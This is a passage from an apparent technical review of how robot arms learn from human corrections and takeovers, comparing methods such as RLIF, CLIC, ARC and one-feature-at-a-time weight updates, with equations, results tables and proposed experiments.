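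With one demonstration and four corrections, adding only the corrected paths reduced the tilt by more than 30 per cent. Adding the bad examples as well reduced it by nearly 50 per cent, which left about 20 per cent less tilt than adding the corrected paths alone. The versions with bad examples also did about as well after one correction as after four. The advantage was smaller in a second task, wiping a whiteboard. The version that included the robot's plan did best there, leaving about half as much of the board uncleaned as using demonstrations alone.

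These results support recording both the original and the corrected path, which is necessary for treating a correction as an improvement. They don't support using the pair only as a comparison, because every version still used the corrected path as a good example. The results also come from a fairly small set of tasks, each with one measure of success.

The labels can be wrong. In a separate study, eight people watched a robot arm put a peg in a hole, pour from a cup, and draw and erase a square, with errors planted in some of the runs. People typically intervened two to four seconds after an error began, so the researchers decided to record the preceding behaviour as bad. But participants spent about as long correcting error-free runs as faulty ones. Pang and colleagues suggest that they had started to expect mistakes. A robot that gives rejected behaviour a negative weight would therefore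 learn to avoid some behaviour that was fine.

### Learning from the decision to take over

A robot can learn from a takeover without copying the person's actions. Luo, Dong and colleagues (2023) proposed using the takeover as a penalty in *RLIF*. The step just before a person takes control gets a reward of −1, and every other step gets 0. The robot then learns to avoid being interrupted through reinforcement learning, which finds actions that lead to high total reward.

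One argument against treating corrections as optimal is that people often notice a mistake more easily than they can fix it. A safety driver may slam on the brakes just before a collision. A car that copied the driver would learn to brake hard at the last moment instead of avoiding the danger earlier. RLIF includes the driver's actions in its data but doesn't assume they are good. It needs no separate task reward, but it needs people to intervene more often after bad actions than after good ones.

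Luo and colleagues tested this with simulated experts of different skill. The table covers two tasks, turning a pen in a robot hand and making a two-legged figure walk. A score of 100 matches a reference expert. The copying learner follows Kelly and colleagues' method. In the first version, the expert took over when the learner's action differed enough from the expert's, and in the second, it took over at random on 85 per cent of steps.

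| Task and expert's score | Copying, takeovers when actions differ | Copying, frequent random takeovers | Penalty, well-timed takeovers | Penalty, random takeovers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pen, about 90 | 73.5 | 74.3 | 88.5 | 42.9 |
| Pen, about 40 | 60.0 | 29.3 | 80.9 | 34.1 |
| Pen, about 10 | 28.5 | 9.5 | 64.0 | 28.3 |
| Walking, about 110 | 53.6 | 112.7 | 109.0 | 106.5 |
| Walking, about 70 | 44.8 | 69.7 | 99.7 | 75.6 |
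| Walking, about 20 | 11.9 | 19.7 | 102.9 | 19.1 |

In the walking task with frequent takeovers, the learner that copied its expert did only about as well as that expert. It scored 112.7, 69.7 and 19.7 with experts who scored about 110, 70 and 20. The penalty learner scored around 100 or more with all three experts when the takeovers came at the right moments. With the weakest expert and random timing, it scored only 19.1.

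Much of this advantage comes from the simulated expert's judgement. In the well-timed version, a weak expert chose the corrective actions, but a separate and often much better value function decided when to intervene. The copying learners didn't get that information. The theory makes the same distinction. Let *V*\* be the value of the best policy, *V*ʲ the value of the policy that judges when to intervene, and *V*ᵉ the value of the policy that takes over. Apart from the same error term in both cases, the guarantees are

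$$\text{penalty: } \min(V^*-V^{j},\ V^*-V^{e}) \qquad\qquad \text{copying: } V^*-V^{e}$$

If the three values are 100, 95 and 60, the penalty learner is guaranteed to fall short by at most 5, and the copying learner by at most 40. If the judge is no better than the person's driving, the two guarantees are the same.

Luo and colleagues also had a person supervise a real arm. It learned to insert a peg with a tolerance of 1.5 millimetres, reaching 100 per cent success after six rounds and about 20 minutes. It unfolded a cloth 95 per cent of the time after seven rounds. In both tasks, a supervisor can easily see when something is going wrong. With the cup, a robot trained this way would learn any height the person tolerates. If they stop intervening below 0.40, nothing in its training favours 0.20 over 0.39.

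People also intervene at different times than the simulated expert does. *Q-OIL* (Teegavarapu, Poddar and colleagues, 2026) recorded eight people supervising a simulated robot. The quality of the robot's latest action was almost the same whether or not people took over at that moment. They tended to step in after progress had stalled for a while. Penalizing only the last step may therefore penalize an action that was no worse than the ones before it.

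Q-OIL gives a bonus to the actions people take during a takeover, so that the robot tries similar ones. Ordinary reinforcement learning would pass some of that bonus back to the mistake that provoked the takeover, and the robot could learn to make mistakes to get help. Teegavarapu and colleagues prevent this by estimating future value from the task reward alone. As takeovers become rarer, the bonus has less effect. The method achieved success rates 10 to 50 per cent higher than competing ones in simulation and on real robots. It still includes some direct imitation of the person, and unlike RLIF it needs a task reward.

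*Real-world Reinforcement Learning from Suboptimal Interventions* (2025) also combines imitation with a task reward and adjusts the balance between the two for each state. Its robots reached 90 per cent success in at most half the time taken by HIL-SERL, an established method for reinforcement learning with takeovers.

### Between a single target and a bare comparison

A robot can also learn directly from the action a person supplies without treating it as the only right one. In *From Action Labels to Sets*, Li, Pérez-Dattari and colleagues (2026) interpret each correction as a set of acceptable actions. They first released their method, CLIC (contrastive policy learning from interactive corrections), in 2025 under the title *Beyond Behavior Cloning*.

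The simplest set contains every action that is closer to the person's action than to the robot's. For a push from 0.80 to 0.60, that is every height below 0.70, just as in the comparison above. A robot's action usually has many dimensions, though, and half of that space is still a lot. CLIC therefore uses one of two smaller sets:

- **A cone** opens in the direction of the correction. It starts somewhere between the robot's action and the person's, and the designer chooses how wide it is.
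- **A ball** surrounds the person's action. Its radius is at most the distance between the two actions, and when the radius shrinks to zero, the method becomes ordinary copying.

Whether to use a ball or a cone depends on how complete the correction is. A ball around 0.60 has a radius of at most 0.20, so it covers heights from 0.40 to 0.80 and leaves out the ideal of 0.20. In general, a ball can contain the ideal only if the person pushed the trajectory at least halfway there. A cone can contain it after even a tiny push if the direction is roughly right.

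Training shifts the policy's probability into the set but keeps the existing proportions within it. Suppose the policy chooses heights of 0.80, 0.60 and 0.40 with probabilities of 50, 30 and 20 per cent. If a sharp boundary at 0.70 excludes 0.80, the new target is 60 per cent for 0.60 and 40 per cent for 0.40. A robot that copied the correction would aim for 100 per cent at 0.60. CLIC uses a soft boundary to allow for errors in the correction. Li, Pérez-Dattari and colleagues prove that if every set contains a good action, and the person might correct any bad action the robot still tries, repeated corrections in the same situation eventually leave only good actions. The proof covers tasks where the good actions form one connected group.

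Of the experiments here, their simulations come closest to testing the readings directly. A scripted teacher gave the same kinds of correction to several learners on four tasks. In one condition it supplied the right action, and in another it moved the robot's action a small fixed distance in the right direction. The copying learner in the table is a diffusion policy, a network that produces an action by gradually removing noise from a random one. The comparison learner only ranks the teacher's action above the robot's. The figures are success rates in per cent.

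| Task | Copying, right action | Copying, small step | Comparison, right action | Comparison, small step | CLIC cone, right action | CLIC cone, small step |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Push a T-shaped block | 91.5 | 6.0 | 44.0 | 11.0 | 93.1 | 85.3 |
| Fit a square nut | 95.3 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 93.0 | 94.0 |
| Pick up a can | 98.0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 98.3 | 98.3 |
| Lift with two arms | 99.0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 97.0 | 95.5 |

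Copying worked as well as anything else when corrections were complete, but it failed almost completely when they were small steps, for much the same reason as the averaging robot with the cup. A correction that improved an early policy becomes a bad target once the policy has moved past it, and the old targets pull the robot back. CLIC's ball also failed on all four tasks with small steps, because it left out the right action.

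More surprisingly, the bare comparison failed on three of the four tasks even when the teacher was perfect. In the cup example, a comparison worked well because there was only one height to learn and the loss had a single lowest point. But a flexible policy with many possible actions can rank the teacher's action above the robot's and still give most of its probability to actions nobody has compared.

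The results were different when a version of CLIC used several related comparisons to train a simpler policy, whose probability has one peak. It reached between 63 and 99.5 per cent success with right actions. With small steps, it reached 73 to 92 per cent on three tasks but only 6.5 per cent on the nut. An older method that copies small steps with a simple policy did better on the nut, at 24 per cent, and worse on the other three. So assuming only that a correction is an improvement can be enough, but only if the learner has some other source of structure to fill in what the correction leaves open.

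Noise also hurt the diffusion policy, which copies the teacher's actions. When random errors were added to those actions, its success on the nut task fell from 95.3 per cent to zero, while the cone's fell only from 93.0 to 92.5. On the T-shaped block, the diffusion policy lost only about two points. Cones also have to be wide enough to allow for people's errors. With a directional error of 45 degrees, success on the nut task fell when the opening angle was less than 90 degrees. With accurate corrections, it fell when the angle was more than 120 degrees, because the set then included too many bad actions.

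In one comparison, a real robot had to push a T-shaped block into a U-shaped one while a person supplied corrections. Li, Pérez-Dattari and colleagues trained CLIC interactively, then trained two copying methods, one of them a diffusion policy, on the data CLIC had collected. From the ten hardest starting positions, CLIC succeeded eight times, the diffusion policy three times and the other copying method once. CLIC did about as well when they retrained it on the stored data, so its advantage didn't depend on live interaction. But the person was correcting mistakes made by CLIC's own policies, and nobody varied how complete the corrections were.

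Another task suggests that the completeness of a person's corrections may change as a robot learns. A person teaching a robot arm to pour could switch between supplying a complete action and nudging the arm in a direction. They supplied complete actions up to episode 16, then used nudges for fine adjustments. Success rose from 60 per cent at episode 26 to 90 per cent by episode 41. A robot that interpreted every correction the same way would probably misinterpret some of them.

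### Letting the reward decide how much to change

*When, Where, and What to Correct* moves further away from copying by using corrections to guide a robot's own experiments. Its method, Adaptive Residual Correction (ARC), leaves a trained policy unchanged and learns a small adjustment to add to the policy's actions. A person first supervises 8 to 10 runs per task, nudging the arm with a handheld controller when it starts to go wrong.

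To learn when to act, the robot trains a classifier on the five moments before each nudge, which it will also encounter when nobody is helping. This classifier switched on in all ten unassisted runs, while one trained on the moments during the nudges switched on in none.

To learn the directions, the robot looks for joint movements that often occur together. If *r*ᵢ is the list of seven joint adjustments in one nudge, it calculates

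$$M = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} r_i r_i^\top$$

and keeps the leading eigenvectors of *M*, which are the directions that account for most of the movement. Two or three directions captured at least 96 per cent of the squared size of the nudges in each task. The adjusted action is then

$$a = a_B + g\,B\,z$$

where *a*_B is the original policy's action, *g* is 1 when the classifier is on and 0 otherwise, *B* holds the chosen directions, and *z* sets how far to move along each. The robot tries movements in both directions along these axes, and reinforcement learning picks *z* from the task reward.

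The comparison covered 12 real runs per task with each method. The copying method used the same classifier but predicted the person's nudge directly.

| Task | Original policy | Copying the nudges | ARC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stack trays | 7/12 | 3/12 | 12/12 |
| Insert a marker into a groove | 3/12 | 5/12 | 7/12 |
| Stack cups | 2/12 | 3/12 | 8/12 |
| Total | 12/36 | 11/36 | 27/36 |

Overall, copying was no better than leaving the policy alone, and on the trays it was worse. A nudge that makes sense in one position can cause problems in another, for instance by knocking a cup the robot has already placed. But ARC also had the other advantages of searching a smaller space of movements and practising on its own with feedback about whether the task had succeeded.

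The researchers removed the first advantage by training another copying method that could use only ARC's directions and size limits. Its typical adjustment was 0.52 degrees at the joint that moved most, compared with 0.14 for ARC. Along the main direction, the two methods agreed on which way to move in only 38 per cent of cases where the adjustment was large enough to matter. Copying and reward learning therefore chose different movements, but the test didn't measure how often the restricted copying method would have completed the tasks.

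ARC's adjustments may be smaller because the person waited until something was visibly wrong, whereas ARC could act a little earlier, when a smaller movement might be enough. If so, the size of the person's nudge would be a poor target even if the person had recovered as well as possible from where the arm was.

### An experiment that would settle it

A fair test of which reading works better would give both kinds of learner the same corrections and vary how complete those corrections are. It would keep everything else the same, including the features or network, the planning method, the starting behaviour and access to any task reward. Jain and colleagues found a large gap between the two readings, but their learners also updated in different ways, so the gap can't be attributed to the reading alone. RLIF and ARC also use extra information, which comes from a well-timed judge in RLIF and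 a task reward in ARC.

In simulations by Li, Pérez-Dattari and colleagues, copying works when corrections are complete and fails when they are tiny. Most pushes are probably somewhere in between, so a designer needs to know how complete a correction must be for copying to be the better choice. In the cup example, the threshold was eight ninths of the gap, but it would change with a different prior or ideal height.

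Researchers have to measure completeness separately from the correction. They could let people adjust a slow simulation for as long as they liked, record the result as their ideal, and then let them push the real arm only a quarter, half, three quarters or all of the way there. The task should be one where success doesn't reveal the person's ideal, such as choosing the height of a cup. Wang and Fitzgerald's 876 corrections could provide an easier first test, since the true goals are known. Researchers could group the corrections by the fraction of the distance to the goal they covered, then train both learners on each group.

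Replaying stored corrections gives both robots the same data, but in use, people correct different mistakes once the robots behave differently. The comparing robot's second push started at 0.35, while the copying robot's started at 0.60. A full test would therefore also need live sessions in which each robot receives corrections to its own behaviour and the person's reach is limited by the same fraction for both.

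## Whether the person meant every change: learning one feature at a time

In the cup examples, a push could change only the cup's height. A real robot arm may have seven joints, and someone pushing it down will often also tilt the cup or pull it towards themselves. The preference perceptron learns from all these changes, including the accidental ones. To ignore those, a robot first has to work out how a push on its arm changed each feature, and do so quickly enough to alter the rest of the task.

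### From a force to a new path

*Learning Robot Objectives from Physical Human Interaction* (Bajcsy, O'Malley and colleagues, 2017) showed how a robot can learn from a push while it is still moving. Earlier learners such as Jain's used a correction to improve the next attempt. Losey and colleagues later gave a fuller account of the method.

The method treats the person's weights as a hidden part of the situation and each push as evidence about them. An ideal robot would consider every set of weights the person might have, and every push they might still make, before choosing each movement. That calculation is far too slow for an arm that has to respond within about a second, so the researchers take three shortcuts:

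- The robot plans as if it will know the person's weights from the next moment on. It therefore never moves just to find out more, and never relies on the person to move it.
- It keeps a single best estimate of the weights, with no record of its uncertainty.
- It compares whole trajectories instead of working out the long-term value of each force.

For the third shortcut, the robot has to convert a force into a trajectory. It uses a step from Losey and O'Malley's *Trajectory Deformations from Physical Human-Robot Interaction* (2017):

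$$\xi_h = \xi_r + \mu A^{-1} U_h$$

Here ξᵣ is the robot's original trajectory and ξₕ is the corrected one. *U*ₕ lists the person's force at each moment, which is zero except at the moment of the push. The matrix *A* spreads the push along the path, as in Zhang and Dragan's method, and μ converts force into distance.

The corrected trajectory depends on how hard the person pushed, not directly on where the arm ended up. An arm that behaves like a spring moves about twice as far under twice the force, so the corrected trajectory roughly agrees with the arm's actual movement, but only if the designer has matched μ to the arm's stiffness.

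In the original deformation method, the robot followed the new path, which smoothly rejoined the old one, and learned nothing about the person's preferences. Losey and O'Malley expected that learning might reduce the number of pushes, but that deforming the path would be faster and perhaps more intuitive. Losey and colleagues later compared the two in simulation, with a person who didn't want coffee carried over a laptop. The learning robot could avoid the laptop by itself after four corrections. The deforming robot made only local changes, which built up slowly, so the person had to correct it more often and push harder overall.

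### The update, and what it leaves out

The robot assumes that the person picks a corrected trajectory with a high reward but tries to stay close to the original:

$$P(\xi_h \mid \xi_r, \theta) = \frac{\exp\bigl(\theta\cdot\phi(\xi_h) - \lambda|\xi_h-\xi_r|^2\bigr)}{\int \exp\bigl(\theta\cdot\phi(\xi) - \lambda|\xi-\xi_r|^2\bigr)\,d\xi}$$

The denominator covers every trajectory the person could have chosen, and no robot can compute it during a push. Bajcsy and colleagues therefore approximate the exponent by a quadratic around the original trajectory, which gives an integral with a known solution. They simplify the result to

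$$P(\xi_h \mid \xi_r, \theta) \approx \exp\bigl(\theta\cdot[\phi(\xi_h)-\phi(\xi_r)] - \lambda|\xi_h-\xi_r|^2\bigr)$$

They then add a bell-shaped prior with variance α, centred on the robot's initial weights. Taking the logarithm, differentiating with respect to θ and setting the result to zero gives

$$\hat\theta_{t+1} = \hat\theta_t + \alpha\,[\phi(\xi_h)-\phi(\xi_r)]$$

This update is the preference perceptron from coactive learning, with α as the learning rate. The derivation starts with a person choosing among all possible trajectories, which is close to treating the correction as a demonstration. Simplifying the denominator removes every alternative except the original trajectory, so the final update treats the correction as an improvement on the original.

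That simplification leaves a factor out of the denominator. If the reward changes at a steady rate near the original trajectory, with slope *b*, the missing factor is exp(|*b*|²/4λ). The robot has already planned the best trajectory for its current weights, so under those weights the slope is zero and omitting the factor causes no error. The slope is steeper under weights further from the current ones, so the approximation becomes less accurate.

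The mug example shows why the missing factor matters. If each centimetre of lowering is worth *g* to a person, they lower the arm by *g*/(2λ) centimetres. After a push of *d* centimetres, the robot should therefore consider *g* = 2λ*d* the most likely value, which is 2 if λ is 0.05 and the push is 20 centimetres. In the simplified formula, *g* appears only in the product *gd*, so a larger *g* always looks more likely, and only the prior stops the estimate from growing without limit.

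The effort term also doesn't affect the final update, because it doesn't contain θ. Someone who finds the arm heavy and pushes half as far will change the weights about half as much, even though the model was meant to account for their effort.

Small updates limit the error from the approximation, since the robot replans after each one and the next approximation starts from the new weights. Losey and colleagues checked this in a flat simulated world with one unknown weight. They compared the simple update with a robot that assumed the weight was either 0 or 1 and tracked the probability of each. When the simulated person behaved as the model assumes, that robot had a normalised regret of 0.55, compared with 0.62 for the simple update. The test was small because the fuller calculation becomes impractical with several continuous weights.

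The robot repeats this cycle many times a second. It follows its planned path with a springy controller, spreads any force along that path, updates the weights and plans again. The model treats a push that lasts for ten cycles as ten separate corrections, each providing independent evidence.

The robot always replans from the start of the task, not from wherever the person has pushed the arm. If the plan began at the arm's current position, the arm would never resist, and the person couldn't feel how far the robot's plan still was from what they wanted.

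### Learning a single weight from ten people

Bajcsy and colleagues tested the method with ten people and a seven-joint arm carrying a cup. Participants had to get the arm to hold the cup upright, carry it lower, or keep it away from a laptop. They did each task twice with a robot that learned from pushes and twice with one that yielded to a push and then returned to its old path.

People pushed the learning robot with less force and for less time, and its trajectories were closer to the desired ones. All three differences were significant (*p* < 0.0001). Participants' ratings on a seven-point scale favored learning overall, with one exception. Higher scores are better in every row.

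| What participants rated | Robot that ignored pushes | Robot that learned |
|---|---|---|
| Understanding what they wanted | 1.70 | 5.10 |
| Needing little correction | 1.25 | 5.10 |
| Working with them | 1.80 | 4.80 |
| Being easy to anticipate | 4.90 | 4.70 |
| Responding without surprises | 3.10 | 3.70 |

Neither difference in predictability was significant. One participant said that after a hard push the robot sometimes seemed to "fall into another mode". A robot that replans its whole path can change its behaviour where nobody touched it, whereas one that always returns to the same path is easy to predict even when that path is wrong.

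This is good evidence that learning from pushes is better than ignoring them. But each task had only one unknown weight, so the robot couldn't learn anything wrong from an accidental change to another feature. The researchers also measured the cost using only the feature that needed correcting. All ten participants had technical backgrounds and were shown the desired trajectory before they began. Bajcsy and colleagues acknowledge that with more features, the robot would have to work out which ones a person was trying to correct.

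### Guessing which change was intended

The same four researchers addressed this problem the following year. CHAI's *Anca Dragan Teaches Robots How to Behave* (2018), a news item from a Berkeley research centre, reproduces their abstract, which notes that real users' corrections don't isolate what they want to change. The update above is all-at-once learning, because it adjusts the weight of every feature the correction changed. Their alternative is one-at-a-time learning, in which the robot guesses which feature the person meant to change and updates only that weight.

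To make the guess, the robot could ask what an ideal correction to each weight would look like. Let *J*ᵢ list how the features of the robot's best trajectory would change if weight *i* changed slightly. (These lists are the columns of the matrix *H* in the Kalman filter described earlier.) If Δφ is the observed feature change, the model is

$$P(\Delta\phi \mid i) \propto \exp\bigl(|J_i\cdot\Delta\phi|\bigr)$$

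The robot picks the weight for which this is largest. But calculating *J*ᵢ takes too long during a push, so Losey and colleagues assume that changing a weight mainly changes its own feature. The robot then simply finds the feature that changed most, updates that feature's weight in the usual way, and leaves the other weights unchanged.

Suppose a person pushes a cup towards the table and accidentally tilts it. Closeness to the table rises by 0.30 and tilt rises by 0.12. The learning rate is 1. The robot starts with a weight of 0 on closeness and −0.5 on tilt, so it correctly tries to keep the cup upright.

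| | Weight on closeness to table | Weight on tilt |
|---|---|---|
| Before the push | 0 | −0.50 |
| After all-at-once learning | 0.30 | −0.38 |
| After one-at-a-time learning | 0.30 | −0.50 |

The robot that updates all features at once now penalizes tilting the cup less than before, so the person may have to push again to undo that, while the robot that updates one feature at a time has learned only what the person meant.

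That result depends on how the designer scaled tilt. If a tilt of 90 degrees counts as 1, a change of 0.12 is about 11 degrees. If 30 degrees counts as 1 instead, the same push changes tilt by 0.36. Tilt is then the feature that changed most, so the robot raises the weight on tilt by 0.36 and learns nothing about the table.

All-at-once learning depends on scale too. Tripling the scale of tilt triples both the change in its weight and the effect of each unit of weight, so the accidental tilt has nine times as much influence on the reward. But the robot still learns to carry the cup closer to the table. With one-at-a-time learning, once the scale of tilt is more than two and a half times the original, the robot changes only the weight on tilt and learns nothing about distance from the table.

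Losey and colleagues say in a footnote that they normalise the features to have the same sensitivity. This is sensible, but the designer still has to decide how many degrees of tilt are equivalent to a centimetre of height. Scaling every feature from 0 to 1 doesn't settle that, because the designer chooses what counts as 1.

The rule also doesn't show how uncertain the guess is. If each *J*ᵢ has length 1 and the two changes were equally likely beforehand, the model gives a 54 per cent chance that the person meant to change the height and a 46 per cent chance that they meant to change the tilt. A steeper version of the formula would give the height a higher probability, but none of these studies measured how steep it should be. A robot that followed the third reading would keep both explanations until another push helped to separate them.

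### When the assumption holds

Losey and colleagues first tested the rule on simulated people. A robot carried coffee across a flat world, and the person wanted the coffee closer to the table but had no preference about its distance from their body. The robot began with a weight of zero on both features, so only its weight for distance from the table was wrong.

When the person guided the robot perfectly, the two rules gave the same result, because there were no accidental changes to filter out. The researchers then simulated a clumsy person who tended to pull the cup towards themselves. That person corrected the one-at-a-time robot during 3.56 timesteps on average, about a third fewer than the 5.24 for the all-at-once robot. The all-at-once robot had wrongly learned early on that the person wanted the cup close to their body, and the person then had to undo that.

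The simulation shows that the rule works when its assumption is true. In the simulation, the clumsy person wanted to change exactly one weight and changed any others by accident.

Mehta and colleagues also say that updating one weight at a time can help a robot filter out people's imperfect pushes.

### The study with twelve people

Losey and colleagues then compared the rules on a real arm that carried a cup to a table. The two unknown weights were for the cup's height and tilt. Only the height weight was wrong in the simple task, while both were wrong in the harder one. Twelve people saw the robot's initial trajectory and the desired one, then tried both rules on both tasks.

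The table gives results for one-at-a-time learning relative to all-at-once learning. "Final path" means the path the robot would plan with its final weights.

| Measure | Only height wrong | Height and tilt wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Updates in the wrong direction | Fewer | Fewer |
| Match between final and true weights | No significant difference | Better |
| Height on the final path | Further from the ideal | Closer to the ideal |
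| Tilt on the final path | Closer to the ideal | Closer to the ideal |
| Total distance the weights moved | Shorter | No significant difference |
| Time and force spent correcting | No significant difference | No significant difference |

The clearest benefit is the reduction in wrong-way updates, which appeared for both weights and in both tasks. Participants also said the one-at-a-time robot was better at learning what they meant to change and left them less to undo. But they didn't feel significantly more successful at teaching it, and they didn't find its mistakes easier to correct.

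The most awkward result came from the simple task, where people needed to correct only the height. This fits the rule's assumption that people correct one feature at a time, yet the robot learned the height less well than it did with all-at-once learning. Ngui and colleagues accurately summarise the earlier paper as showing that updating the feature that changed most reduced unintended learning, but a robot that learns this way can also learn less of the intended change.

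The rule may explain this. Whenever a push changes tilt more than height, the whole update goes to tilt, and the robot learns nothing about height at that moment, while an all-at-once robot would have learned something about both. Updates could go to tilt more often as the height improves. Suppose the cup starts 0.30 too high, each update halves the remaining error, and the person's grip adds 0.12 of accidental tilt every time. After two updates the height error is 0.075, less than the accidental tilt, so the third update goes to tilt. If the accidental tilt shrinks along with the push, updates keep going to height. The published averages don't show which of these happened.

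Losey and colleagues suggest that learning one feature at a time did better in the harder task because teaching several things is more complicated, which gives the robot more chances to learn something wrong. In that task, when the robot learned all the features at once, its weights often moved away from the true ones before people brought them back.

The result for the harder task may also partly reflect how well people adapt to a rule they understand. The researchers told participants which rule the robot was using and how it would interpret their pushes. They gave no advice about how to teach, but someone who knows that the robot learns one feature at a time can fix the height first and then the tilt. Someone who hasn't been told the rule might push quite differently.

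The simulation had also predicted that people would use less effort, but the study didn't find this. It also found no overall difference in regret for the trajectories the arm followed while people were correcting it. The robot did end the task with better weights, which would matter most if it kept them for later tasks.

### People who mean two things at once

The obvious objection to learning one feature at a time is that people can intend several changes with one movement. Someone may lower a cup and straighten it with a single turn of the wrist. The robot then learns from only one of these changes and discards the other as accidental.

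Losey and colleagues reasonably reply that the restriction applies only to a single moment, so the person can change one feature now and another a moment later. They may not have to plan this, because a long push produces many updates. Suppose the height is wrong by 0.30 and the tilt by 0.20, the push aims to fix both, and each update halves the error it addresses. The one-at-a-time robot first halves the height error to 0.15. Tilt is now the larger error, so the next update halves that to 0.10. After four updates the errors are 0.075 and 0.05, which the all-at-once robot reaches in two updates.

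A robot that learns one feature at a time can still learn everything the person meant, but with four intended changes it would need roughly four times as many updates. Mehta and colleagues make the same criticism. In their study, which used tasks with three or four features, some participants corrected the one-at-a-time robot for a long time without reducing its regret much, and others gave up after a few corrections. But the same happened with the rule that ignores unexplained pushes, and the study didn't include ordinary all-at-once learning, so it doesn't show that updating every weight would have worked better.

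The reply is weaker when the changes depend on each other, as they did in Li and colleagues' study, where people corrected the robot arms carrying the grocery bag. A person can divide a correction into steps only if each step makes sense by itself or the robot considers the steps together.

Other methods try to identify the intended changes without limiting them to one. In *Learning under Misspecified Objective Spaces*, Bobu, Bajcsy and colleagues (2018) check whether the person could have made the same change more easily. If so, the robot has less reason to think the person intended it. Wang and Fitzgerald instead use a neural network to learn, over many corrections, which differences between the corrected and planned paths matter, without trying to isolate the intended feature. That may average out random accidents, but it can't remove a bias that most people share, such as tilting the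 cup whenever they push it down.

A person's words can also help the robot choose which features to update. Abi Nader, Lee and colleagues tested a version of all-at-once learning in *QuickLAP* (2025), in which a language model picks out the features that the person's words refer to. The push then changes the weights of those features freely and leaves the other weights almost fixed. The words can refer to two or three features, so the robot doesn't have to assume the person meant only one. *Flexible Language-Guided Representation Editing for Adaptive Robot Behavior* (2026) similarly uses words to infer which features matter, but not how much.

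The benefit of this filter varied widely in simulation. In a driving scene with a traffic cone and a puddle, it reduced the error in the learned weights from 0.59 to 0.30. On a robot arm avoiding a block, it reduced the error only from 0.102 to 0.100. If the language model picked the right features on the arm, accidental changes caused little of the error there. The robot must also estimate how much to change each weight, which no rule for choosing features can determine.

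### Asking people what they meant

Neither study of one-at-a-time learning recorded what participants intended by each push. The researchers inferred intent from the task, but a person correcting both height and tilt may have been working on either or both at any moment. The disagreement is largely about how often people mean more than one change, so the most useful experiment would be to ask them. Participants could push the arm, watch a replay and mark when they were trying to change the height, the tilt or both.

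Researchers could then train three robots on the same recorded pushes. One would update every weight, one would update only the weight of the feature that changed most, and one would update only the weights the participant had marked. The third robot would show how much knowing the person's intention improves learning. If it did no better than the first, accidental changes would not be the main problem. If it did much better than both, the designer would need a better way to guess what people mean than picking the feature that changed most.

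The recordings would also help with the problem of scale. When someone says they were changing only the height, any tilt in that push is accidental. Dividing each feature by the typical size of its accidental changes would put all the features on the same scale. In the cup example, a tilt of 11 degrees would count for little if people often tilt the cup that much by accident.

The live part of the experiment should include people who know the robot's rule and people who don't, and should test both groups with one, two or four of the robot's weights wrong. If one-at-a-time learning helps only those who know the rule, its success would depend on training users. Researchers should also let people stop when they are satisfied and record how long that takes, because in the twelve-person study the robot learned better but participants didn't spend less time or use less force.

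## Corrections about things the robot does not represent

A robot that learns weights for a fixed set of features can interpret a push only in terms of those features. *Aligning Robot and Human Representations* (2023) argues that nobody can realistically specify in advance every feature that may matter to a person. Eventually, someone will correct the robot for something it doesn't measure.

Suppose a robot arm carries a cup past someone who wants it further from their body. They push it away from themselves with 4 newtons and, because of the angle of their hand, downwards with 3 newtons. The robot measures height above the table but not distance from people, so it detects only the drop in height. Whether it treats the push as a demonstration or as an improvement, it moves closer to the table and stays just as close to the person. Learning one feature at a time wouldn't help, because the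 measured feature that changed most would still be height, which the person didn't mean to change.

Keeping track of uncertainty doesn't solve the problem either. The Kalman filter's covariance shrinks by the same amount whatever the correction was, so the robot would become more certain about height after a push that had nothing to do with height. Any probability distribution over weights only shows how likely those weights are relative to each other, and its probabilities add up to 1 even if all the weights are wrong. Bobu and colleagues therefore have the robot also check whether any of its possible weights explain the push. In November 2026, Wang and Fitzgerald still describe such corrections as difficult to interpret.

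### Measuring wasted effort

In this example, the sideways force is the evidence that something is missing from the robot's representation. Someone who only wanted the cup lower could have pushed straight down with less effort.

Bobu and colleagues turn this into a test. The robot spreads the person's force *u*ₕ along its path to get the corrected trajectory, then calculates that trajectory's features. Next it searches for the smallest force *u*\* that would have produced the same features. If people prefer less effort, the probability of the observed push, given those features, is approximately proportional to

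$$\beta^{k/2}\exp\bigl(-\beta\,(|u_h|^2 - |u^*|^2)\bigr)$$

Here *k* is the number of dimensions of the force, and β is the reliability coefficient from the choice model. The reward doesn't appear because every push being compared leads to the same features, so the robot can do this without knowing the weights. The value of β that makes the observed push most likely is

$$\hat\beta = \frac{k}{2\,(|u_h|^2 - |u^*|^2)}$$

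If forces in the example are only vertical or sideways, *k* is 2. The person's push has a squared size of 4² + 3² = 25, and a straight push down would have needed 3² = 9, so the wasted effort is 16. The estimate is 2/(2 × 16), or about 0.06. If another person pushes down with 3 newtons and slips sideways with 0.5 newtons, the wasted effort is 0.25 and the estimate is 4.

The estimate also depends on how hard people push. A gentle push of 0.5 newtons sideways and 0.375 down, in the same direction as the first push, wastes only 0.25 and also gets an estimate of 4. A gentle push to correct for a missing feature can therefore look well explained. It changes the weights less than a hard push would, though several gentle pushes could add up.

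### Learning less from a poor fit

The robot next has to decide which values of β̂ are low. Researchers record pushes whose purpose they know and estimate β̂ for each. They fit one distribution to the estimates for pushes about features the robot knows and another to those for pushes about features it lacks. The robot then applies Bayes' rule to each new estimate to calculate *p*, the probability that the push concerned a feature it knows.

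Bobu and colleagues write the update in terms of costs. In terms of rewards, it is

$$\hat\theta' = \hat\theta + \alpha\,w\,[\phi(\xi_h) - \phi(\xi_r)], \qquad w = \frac{p\,L_1}{p\,L_1 + (1-p)\,L_0}$$

This is the preference perceptron with an extra factor *w* between 0 and 1. *L*₁ measures how well the new weights explain the feature change, and *L*₀ measures how well random noise explains it. If they explain it equally well, *w* equals *p*, so a robot that assigns a 20 per cent probability to the push concerning a known feature moves its weights a fifth as far as usual. The robot learns normally when *p* is 1 and not at all when *p* is 0. Since *L*₁ depends on the new weights, the robot has to solve the equation numerically.

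*L*₀ comes from a bell curve centred on zero change in the features, and the designer has to choose the curve's width. If the curve is far too narrow or far too wide, *L*₀ approaches zero and the robot goes back to learning from every correction.

### Results with real pushes

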